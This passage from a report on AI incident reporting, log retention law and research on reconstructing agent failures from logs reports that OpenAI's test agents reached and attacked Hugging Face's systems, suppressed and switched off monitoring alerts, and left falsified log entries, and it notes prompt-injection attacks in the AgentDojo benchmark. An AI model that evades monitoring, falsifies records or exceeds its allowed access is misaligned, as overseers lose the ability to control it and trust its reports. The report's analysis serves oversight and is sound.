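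The European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for that guidance. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious, who has which obligations, and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties in other EU laws. The Commission expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

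### Incidents involving general-purpose models

The company that supplies the agent's model may have its own incident duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

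The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet the duty. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to deadlines like those in Article 73: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The chapter also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Signatories also commit to report the chain of events, analyse the root cause, and keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

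The five-year commitment is ten times the minimum retention period for a high-risk system's logs, but it covers only what the company gathers about an incident, not its routine records. If the model company deletes prompts after 30 days and learns about the rejected nurses after nine months, it has little left to document. The Code is also voluntary. Signing it does not create a formal presumption of compliance, as the preamble to the Omnibus notes, although providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

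It is unclear whether these duties would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Act excludes research, testing and development on models before they go on the market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents reached real systems, though OpenAI had not meant them to.

### Data protection and fuller logs

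A log that can explain why the agent rejected Anna Huber contains her name, her employment history and the result of her licence check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. These rules, called data minimisation and storage limitation, push companies towards short logs with few details, but an investigator usually wants long, detailed ones.

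The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26(6) applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Reading that exception narrowly fits the two laws together better, because a broad reading would let a company defeat the minimum by citing storage limitation to delete its logs early. Once the logging duty applies, keeping the log is a legal obligation, which the GDPR accepts both as a ground for processing data and as a limit on the right to erasure. On this reading, the software firm could refuse to delete a rejected applicant's entries in the first six months, but would need a separate justification for keeping them longer.

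The clinic can't rely on this legal obligation until December 2027. To keep full logs before then, it needs another legal ground, most likely its legitimate interest in being able to check and defend its decisions.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended a similar compromise for ordinary computer logs in 2021. It advised organisations to keep logs of access to personal data for six months to a year in most cases, and longer if they can justify it. That advice predates the AI Act and doesn't concern agents, but the Act's minimum is at the lower end of its range. The advice suggests that a regulator would let a clinic keep recruitment logs for a year if the clinic could explain why it needs them.

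Companies can also reduce the conflict by storing a log's contents separately from its structure. The clinic might keep the times, tool names and correlation identifiers for several years, and keep the applicants' names and CVs elsewhere, under stricter access and for a shorter time. OpenTelemetry recommends a similar separation for prompts in production systems. Replacing names with codes helps as well, but an investigator who sees only codes can't discover that the server mishandles changed surnames, so somebody must keep the key that links the codes to the names.

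The conflict is greater for sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The Omnibus allows companies to process such data to detect and correct bias if other data wouldn't be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and must not pass it to other parties. If the software firm tested its agent for ethnic bias and fixed what it found, a later investigator could read about the test but probably couldn't repeat it on the same data.

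Data protection law affects the tool servers most, which is where the AI Act is weakest. If the licence firm handles applicants' data on the clinic's behalf, the GDPR requires it to delete or return that data when the service ends, unless the law obliges it to keep a copy. Article 19 of the AI Act obliges the software firm to keep logs that it controls, but no such article applies to the licence firm. The licence firm therefore needs instructions from the clinic to keep its search records for a fixed period in case of an investigation, and those instructions have to match its Article 25(4) agreement with the software firm.

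## Financial rules, US state laws and court orders on keeping records

The EU AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027 and cover only high-risk systems. Until then, and for all other agents, legal duties to keep records come mostly from financial regulation, US state laws and the rules of litigation. Some of these rules require a company to create records before anything goes wrong. Others require it to report an incident, and the report may be only a few sentences long. Once a lawsuit is likely, a company must also preserve the relevant records it already has, and it may have to hand them over.

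| Source | Duty | Binding on | Reach to the operator of an outside tool server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Create logs; report major incidents | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Mainly through its contract with the financial firm |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 (US) | Create and keep records of orders and communications | Broker-dealers | Only if it prepares or keeps records the broker must have |
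| NIST SP 800-53 (US) | Create audit records | Federal agencies; optional for most others | Through a contract with an agency |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Log and monitor agents | Nobody | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Report critical safety incidents | Developers of the largest AI models | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Report critical safety incidents | The largest of those developers | None |
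| Preservation and disclosure in US lawsuits | Keep and hand over existing records | The parties | Full if it is a party; otherwise by subpoena |

### Records that financial firms must create

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Its detailed logging rules are in Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774.

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt runs an agent that blocks cards when it suspects fraud. A tool server run by another firm gives the agent a fraud score for each payment. One afternoon the server returns wrong scores, and the agent blocks 3,000 cards.

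Article 12 requires the bank to log events related to access, changes to its systems, their operation and network traffic. The bank must protect these logs against tampering and deletion, detect logging failures, and synchronise its systems' clocks. The regulation doesn't mention prompts or tool results, but it requires enough detail to detect unusual activity, so a supervisor could argue that an entry without the score is inadequate. The bank chooses how long to keep the logs, based on their purpose and its risk assessment. The clock rule covers only the bank's systems, so the timestamps in the scoring firm's logs could still be wrong by minutes.

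DORA affects the scoring firm through Article 30, which lists terms that the bank's contracts with technology suppliers must contain. The firm must help the bank when an incident involves its service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand, and must cooperate with supervisors. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisors rights to inspect, audit and copy documents. These terms are more specific than the AI Act's requirement for an agreement with suppliers. But Article 30 sets no retention period for the firm's logs. The bank has to add one to the contract, or the firm could delete the logs before anyone inspects them.

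European supervisors can also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. In November 2025 they designated 19, mainly large cloud, data and IT companies. A small tool server operator is unlikely to be designated.

US brokers must follow older and more specific rules. Under Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker must keep a memorandum of every order, with its terms, the account, the price, and the times the broker received and entered it. The broker must also record in the memorandum the identity of anyone who entered the order on the customer's behalf, or note that the customer entered it electronically.

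An agent fits neither description well. If a customer asks a broker's agent to put $5,000 "somewhere safe" and it buys a fund of risky bonds, the customer didn't choose the fund and the agent isn't a person. The broker could record this purchase the same way as one the customer picked from a menu, and the memorandum would not show that the agent had misjudged the request.

Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep the memorandum for three years, along with its business communications. These communications would include the agent's messages to the customer, but it is much less clear that they include prompts and tool calls. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, suggests in its 2026 oversight report that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used, but the report creates no new obligation.

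If an outside company prepares or keeps any of these required records for the broker, it must file an undertaking with the SEC to make them available. This requirement would cover a company whose tool server stores order memoranda, but not one whose server only looks up fund prices.

### NIST's audit controls and Singapore's framework

US federal agencies must use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AU-3 requires audit records to show the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. The returns firm's entry for `issue_refund` would meet most of these requirements, although it might identify only the shop, not Dana Reyes.

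NIST's control AU-16 covers logging across organisations. NIST notes that preserving a requester's identity from one organisation to the next is often difficult. The first system often records who made the request, while later ones record only that it came from somebody authorised. The refund follows the same pattern. NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all omit AU-16, so an agency gets cross-organisational logging only if it adds the control itself.

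NIST has begun work on agents but has so far mostly asked questions. In August 2025 it published a non-binding proposal to adapt SP 800-53 to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, also non-binding, its cybersecurity centre asked how agents could log their actions and intentions in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie an action to the human who authorised it.

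Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends giving each agent an identity linked to a responsible person or department, and focusing monitoring on high-risk actions such as payments and database changes. A company can follow this advice in its own host application, but would need a contract to obtain anything from a tool server's operator.

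### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced AI models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, it requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

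- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

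The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include logs or a root cause. DORA is stricter, as the Frankfurt bank would have to notify its supervisor of a major incident within a day of becoming aware of it and later submit a final report that includes the root cause.

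SB 53 does not require developers to log what their agents do. Its closest record-keeping rule requires developers who redact the safety documents they publish to keep the unredacted information for five years.

The thresholds exclude most incidents that someone investigating agents would want to know about. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would have been reportable only under the fourth category, and OpenAI could argue that its agents' deception did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. A later discovery comes closer to that category. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

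New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The reports have much the same contents under both laws, but New York's go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to keep details of their safety tests, but the amendments replaced much of that text. Even the earlier version had no rule on logging agents' actions in ordinary use.

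OpenAI says it discovered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026. Counting from that date, if the attack had qualified, the reports would have been due on 4 August in California and, had the act been in force, on 23 July in New York. Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company with poor logs, which discovers incidents later or never, has a later deadline or none. This is a serious weakness in requiring companies to report incidents without also requiring them to keep logs.

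Neither law covers the returns firm, the database firm or the shop, because none of them trains such a model. The laws also don't require a tool server's operator to tell the developer about an incident, although California lets members of the public report one directly.

Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog claimed OpenAI had violated SB 53, which OpenAI denied.

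### The New York Times preservation order

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers joined later. The publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's past output to show how often it had reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of that output, partly because users had asked it to.

In January 2025 the court refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. It asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. Four months later, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would, so Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked the district judge to overturn the order and lost in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails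 To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), the judge found it permissible to infer that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations* (2025) ended the duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve output from accounts linked to websites that the publishers listed.

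Whether data survived depended largely on its date. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) dates the saved data to April through September 2025, although the order came in mid-May. The earlier start is consistent with OpenAI's usual 30-day wait before deletion. If the shop's agent had refunded the wrong Dana Reyes on 1 May 2025, OpenAI would probably still have its copy of the run. If the refund had happened on 1 November, OpenAI would normally have deleted its copy by early December.

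OpenAI keeps that copy under a legal hold, lets only a small legal and security team open it, and uses it only to meet legal obligations. The shop couldn't get it just by asking, and an investigator would probably need a court order or subpoena.

The publishers' experience suggests that this can be slow. They first asked for output logs in May and June 2024. They wanted a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. After agreeing to the smaller number, OpenAI resisted handing over all 20 million, but the district judge upheld the order to produce them. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes the judge's view that the sample's size, the removal of personal details and an existing protective order adequately protected users' privacy.

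OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, about 18 months after the first request, with 19 billion redactions. At a hearing, Wang mentioned a figure of 15.4 million logs, or more than 1,200 redactions per log, and called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

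In a new motion for sanctions, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of breaking the preservation order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI went on deleting conversations and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million it had selected. They also allege that it compressed tens of billions of others, which made them unsearchable, and misled the court about its ability to search the rest. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions.

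Investigating a single agent run would be easier, because the account and time narrow the search. But the dispute over compression shows that a company can keep a record in a form that takes months of argument to use.

The operator of a tool server generally has no duty to preserve its logs for a lawsuit it isn't a party to until it receives a subpoena. The subpoena can require it to produce only what it still has.

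### Contracts with zero data retention

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts with OpenAI, under which it never logs their prompts or the model's answers. The New York order does not mention these customers and did not have to exempt them, because it covered logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had no logs for these customers.

ChatGPT Enterprise customers were exempt for a different reason. Their conversations exist, and each customer's administrators decide how long to keep them, but Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May 2025 that the order excluded them. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI also says that it doesn't have "possession, custody, or control" of those logs. US litigation raises the same question as the AI Act's phrase "under their control", because a company can run the software that produces a record and still argue that the record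 belongs to somebody else.

If the shop in the refund example had a zero-data-retention contract with OpenAI, its transcript would be the only full record of what the model received and wrote. An investigator could not compare it with OpenAI's copy to check whether the host had cut the second account from the list. The shop would also have the most reason to prefer one explanation over another. The database firm and the returns firm would still have their own logs, because the contract binds only OpenAI.

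On the first day, anyone investigating such a deployment should therefore ask the customer to preserve evidence before asking anyone else. A customer that wants the privacy of such a contract can still store complete transcripts itself, under its own access rules. Without them, it might not be able to prove that its agent behaved properly.

A court can sometimes order a company to start recording. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a US copyright case from 2007, the operators of the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy had switched off their server logs. A federal magistrate judge held that data passing briefly through the server's memory was evidence, and ordered them to save it with users' IP addresses masked. The district judge upheld the order, but the courts limited the ruling to the facts of that case. A similar order against a model provider or a stateless tool server is conceivable,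 but it would only capture later calls and could not recover the one that caused the harm.

### What California's lawsuit could bring out

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. It relies on general California laws much older than SB 53.

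Before suing, the state had tried to get documents from OpenAI, and it served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to Boone, OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

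OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents during testing in which it lost control of its agents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. SB 53 would require OpenAI to report such an incident as a loss of control only if somebody was hurt.

Now that it has sued, the state can demand documents, question employees under oath, and ask a judge to penalise OpenAI if it refuses. These records would be the most useful:

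| Record | What it could establish | Why outsiders lack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff messages from May to July | When anyone first suspected a link with Hugging Face, and why the test continued after the June alert | METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's own conduct |
| The full list of incidents behind the figure of 80 | How many reached other companies' systems, and whether the 27 public cases use the same definition | The state says it received only general descriptions of some of them |
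| Transcripts and message boards from outside METR's period | Whether agents had behaved similarly before, and what they did inside OpenAI afterwards | METR's agreement excluded them |
| METR's private report | What OpenAI removed from the public version | OpenAI controlled the redactions |

The staff messages matter most, because they could test OpenAI's statement that it learned of its role only on 20 July.

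The public might see little of this even if the state gets all of it, because courts often let companies mark documents as confidential, and a settlement could end the case before either side files them. The state could also wait more than a year for it if OpenAI resists as it did in New York.

The state can also subpoena records from other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal (the agents had used a Modal customer's sandbox). In a future case, it can subpoena the operator of a tool server. But the lawsuit came 126 days after the attack ended. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days, and had no reason to save them, would have deleted its last entries about the attack in October.

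## Experiments on reconstructing agent failures from logs

Even if a court or regulator obtains the logs in time, someone still has to work out what went wrong. A single agent run can take hours to read, and METR's AI analysts at OpenAI made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well people and AI models do this work, mostly by testing the models on failures that already have an agreed explanation.

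### Right answers without evidence

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models claim only what a log establishes. They used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which agents pay bills while attackers try to insert instructions into the documents. Before each tool call, the agent had to briefly describe what it was doing and list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as `in-3`.

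A fixed rule selected 64 cases from 96 candidate runs. Each case concerns one tool call and one value in it, such as an account number, and asks three questions:

- Does the value appear in the user's own request?
- Which earlier records contain it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

A program worked out the correct answers from the complete records, so the scoring didn't depend on anyone's judgement. The readers were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with reasoning switched off.

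In one case, the agent opened a bill containing the account number UK12345678901234567890, and the log stored the bill's text as `act-01.result`. The agent then sent money to that account and cited `in-3`. Sonnet received the tool log and the agent's description of what it did, but not the user's request or the table that links each label to a record.

The first and third questions can't be answered from this evidence. For the third, `in-3` may well be the bill, but nothing supplied confirms it. The second is easy, because the number appears in `act-01.result`. Sonnet answered that the agent had cited the bill, and gave the same answer after the researchers added the table showing that `in-3` meant `act-01.result`. Both answers were correct, but the first was a guess. If a forged invoice had contained the same account number, a similar guess could have identified the wrong document with the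 same apparent certainty.

Yun and colleagues ran two studies on the 64 cases, with 512 readings in each. In the first, they gave the readers the tool log alone or with the agent's account, the original inputs (including the user's request and the table of labels), or both. The agent's account did not help the readers find the value. Luna found every earlier record containing it in 60 cases with the tool log alone and in 55 with the account added, and Sonnet did so in 64 and 63. But the account led them to guess about citations. Without the original inputs, Luna made 27 unsupported claims about what the agent had cited, and Sonnet made 28.

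The second study varied only the table and the spelling of the labels, which were either the originals or random strings. These are the results for the third question, out of 64 cases:

| Reader | Evidence | Supported finding | Justified "can't tell" | Unsupported claim | Matches the complete record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | No table | 31 | 7 | 21 | 43 |
| Luna | Table | 49 | 0 | 9 | 49 |
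| Luna | No table, random labels | 28 | 14 | 15 | 39 |
| Luna | Table, random labels | 48 | 0 | 6 | 48 |
| Sonnet | No table | 24 | 2 | 28 | 46 |
| Sonnet | Table | 49 | 0 | 9 | 49 |
| Sonnet | No table, random labels | 26 | 2 | 28 | 46 |
| Sonnet | Table, random labels | 52 | 0 | 7 | 52 |
| Ordinary program | No table | 36 | 28 | 0 | 36 |
| Ordinary program | Table | 64 | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The first three result columns don't always add up to 64, because a reader could also err by omitting a record or by declining to answer when the evidence was sufficient. A finding that the agent cited nothing can count as supported.

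In 28 of the cases, the answer depended on the table, so a model without it should have declined to answer. With the original labels and no table, Sonnet declined only two and made 26 unsupported claims, 22 of which happened to be right. Luna declined seven and made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of which were right. Random labels reduced Luna's unsupported claims to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

When the researchers weighted the 13 banking tasks equally, the table raised the share of justified answers by 32 percentage points for Sonnet and 14 for Luna with the original labels. With random labels, the gains were 36 points for Sonnet and 13 for Luna, though the 13-point gain could be due to chance.

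The ordinary program, which the researchers call a deterministic comparator, uses no AI. It searches for matching text and looks up labels in the table. In every condition, it either answered each of the three questions correctly or declined when it should have. But when the table was missing, it would rank below both AI readers on a test that only compared answers with the complete record, because it did not guess.

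Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem, because both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases where they had the original labels but not the table. Even with the table, each reader failed to give a justified answer in 12 to 16 of the 64 cases, most often because it added a record that didn't belong or declined unnecessarily.

The readers differed more on the other two questions. The second study never gave them the user's request, so they could not tell whether the value appeared in it. Luna still gave a definite answer in 33 of 256 readings, and Sonnet did so in one. Luna found the complete set of earlier records in 48 to 52 cases, depending on the condition, and Sonnet in 62 to 64.

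These error rates come from one simulated bank, with one answer per case and condition and no human investigators for comparison. Newer models with reasoning switched on might guess less. But no reader can tell what `in-3` refers to unless someone kept the table, and keeping it takes very few resources. The handle `rf_29` in the refund example is the same kind of label.

### Who&When: naming the agent and the step

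Working out why a run failed is harder than tracing where an account number came from, and no program can look up the answer. Failure attribution means identifying the agent responsible for a failed run and the step where it made the decisive mistake. Most of the research concerns teams of agents that divide up a task, for example with one planning and another browsing the web.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such mistakes, they use the earliest. In the refund example, assuming the model received both accounts, the decisive mistake was choosing 4471, because asking Reyes for an address at that point would have prevented the wrong payment.

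The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Software assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They often had to open the websites an agent had visited to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion.

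The researchers then had GPT-4o analyse the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halving the log to narrow down where the mistake was. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and going step by step was best for identifying the step, with an average accuracy of 14.2%.

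When GPT-4o read the whole log of a Magentic-One run, it named the right agent in more than half of cases but the right step in only about 4%. So in most of the cases where it named the right agent, it had not found the mistake, and an investigator given only the agent's name could not tell. On the longest runs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

### The best results of 2026

Scores have since risen substantially, mainly because the models are better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated the whole-log test with Claude Opus 5 and then tried to improve on the result. In their method, one AI agent turns the log into a graph that links each action to the earlier output it reused. A second agent starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards, checking the original log as it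 goes.

This table gives the percentage of correct answers on Who&When when the reader doesn't know the correct answer to the original task:

| Reader | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
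| GPT-4o, halving the log | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, graph method | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

On the assembled teams, the newer model more than tripled step accuracy with the same simple method. The graph added another 8.8 points, or 11 of the 125 usable logs (a content filter blocked one other log). Weaker models gained much more from better presentation of the logs. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%.

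Links between steps help most when combined with a check on how each agent used the information it received. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found that adding links alone had mixed effects. Checking whether each agent had used its sources faithfully raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points, while shuffling the links and findings between steps lowered step accuracy.

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the highest step score on the 58 Magentic-One runs, 31.0% with the model Kimi K3. It leads the graph method by one run. SIRCA also gives the model information about how the task failed, so the comparison may not be equal.

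*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score, finding the exact step in 90.9% of cases on Who&When Pro, but this benchmark tests a different kind of failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators made each failure by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so the correct answer is unusually certain. RecordRoute is a small statistical model, not a language model. It learns from labelled examples which words tend to mark the faulty step.

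On 218 failures from the TraceElephant benchmark, none of them planted, the same method found the step in 27.1% of cases. It had far fewer examples to learn from, which may explain part of the drop, but planted errors are probably also easier to recognise. An investigator should expect results closer to 27% than to 91%.

Some methods do worse than a fixed guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o tried to find the mistaken step in 143 real agent traces, given each step's name, status and attributes. GPT-4o came within two steps of the mistake in 18% of traces but never named the exact step. Always choosing the middle step gave the right answer in 10% of the information-retrieval traces and 3% of the software ones. GPT-4o is an old model, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do with the same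 traces.

The answer keys are uncertain too. Researchers measure agreement between labellers on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the critical step in each run. Their agreement was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. For TraceElephant, agreement between experts working independently was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. A reasonable expert may therefore defend some of the AI readers' answers that were marked wrong on long runs.

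### Removing fields from the record

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant to measure how much a fuller record helps. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received, such as its instructions and the messages visible to it. The researchers examined the 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from such logs.

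TraceElephant has 220 failed runs from three systems, with inputs, outputs, tool logs and descriptions of each system. The researchers removed parts of these records and measured how often an AI agent that could search them still found the cause:

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (the task, the agents' settings, the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
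| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is relative, from 17% to 30%. Step accuracy falls most when inputs are missing, because an agent's bad output alone doesn't show whether the agent received bad information or misused good information. Tool servers' logs also lack those inputs.

Rerunning parts of the failed system raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. This would often be impossible after a real incident, because the tools and their data would have changed.

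*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested a failure much like the refund. A workflow has to update one record, but one component selects a valid reference to a different record. A later component follows the reference correctly, the update succeeds, and a final check finds that the wrong record has changed. Zhu and Pu created 216 runs with this failure and 96 without a fault, then gave five models different versions of each run's trace.

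With the full trace, the models detected nearly every failure and identified the step where it began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu also made a version of the trace containing only fields with general equivalents in OpenTelemetry's conventions. With that version, the models still detected nearly every failure, but none identified the origin in more than 0.5% of cases. About 99% of their answers pointed to the visible damage. In the refund example, this would mean blaming `issue_refund` rather than the choice between the two accounts. The version used a conservative set of fields, so an operator who chose to record messages and arguments would keep more information.

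Removing one kind of information at a time, in 144 of the faulty runs, showed which kinds mattered:

| Trace available | Right origin, range across the five models |
| --- | --- |
| Full trace | 40.3–100% |
| Without the reference each component selected | 0% |
| Without the registry showing what each reference pointed to | 9.0–66.0% |
| Without tool inputs and state changes | 81.2–100% |
| Only components' identities, selected references, the registry and the final check | 86.1–100% |

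Four of the five models were at least as accurate when the record omitted tool inputs and state changes, perhaps because those details drew attention to later events. For this kind of failure, having the right links in the record matters more than its length.

The zero in the table is partly due to the experiment's design. Zhu and Pu made the runs in pairs with different origins, and the two traces in a pair are identical without the selected reference. A reader could not have told them apart but could still have guessed right in some cases. The test on real failures is more convincing. Across 218 TraceElephant runs, the five models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with the full trace, and in none after the researchers blanked out the content.

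The identical pairs also tested whether models would report that the evidence was insufficient. Every model did so when the traces contained little detail. When the traces looked detailed but lacked the deciding fact, Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time, despite instructions to decline.

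Instructing the models to first rule out other explanations lowered the first three figures to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% but did not help the last two models. It also raised the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined from 24% to 34%. A long log with one crucial gap may therefore mislead an AI investigator more than a log that is obviously incomplete.

Missing records also cause failures in practice. In *SHERAGENT*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 alerts about ordinary computer intrusions at a large internet company, concentrating on cases that the company's existing AI tool had handled badly. Lost log data was among the main causes of the tool's failures. In their example, conventional tools could not trace an attack back to a downloaded file because the log had no entry for a program running a malicious script.

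### What the tests leave out

All the failure attribution tests give the reader a single record of the run, already in order. Chen and colleagues captured theirs with software that intercepted every request to the model. Nobody had to reconcile two firms' clocks or ask a supplier for logs it might have deleted.

Losing one firm's log also differs from losing a field. The removal experiments take the same field out of every component's entries, but if the database firm deleted its log, an investigator would lose only that component's entries, and all of them. Researchers could test this on their existing data by deleting every entry that one component wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) considers a more extreme loss and proposes building traceability into the text as the agents generate it, which helps only if somebody set it up before the incident.

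The Who&When benchmark always attributes a failure to one of the agents. If the database firm's server had malfunctioned and returned only account 4471, the agent would have acted reasonably on what it received, and the benchmark would have no label for the real cause. Zhu and Pu, by contrast, include tool calls and retrieval among the possible origins of a failure.

None of the tests includes falsified log entries like those METR found in OpenAI's transcripts. The project that produced Yun and colleagues' banking runs planned an attack to make an agent cite the wrong document, but none of its 214 completed runs delivered it. Its attackers also couldn't alter stored logs.

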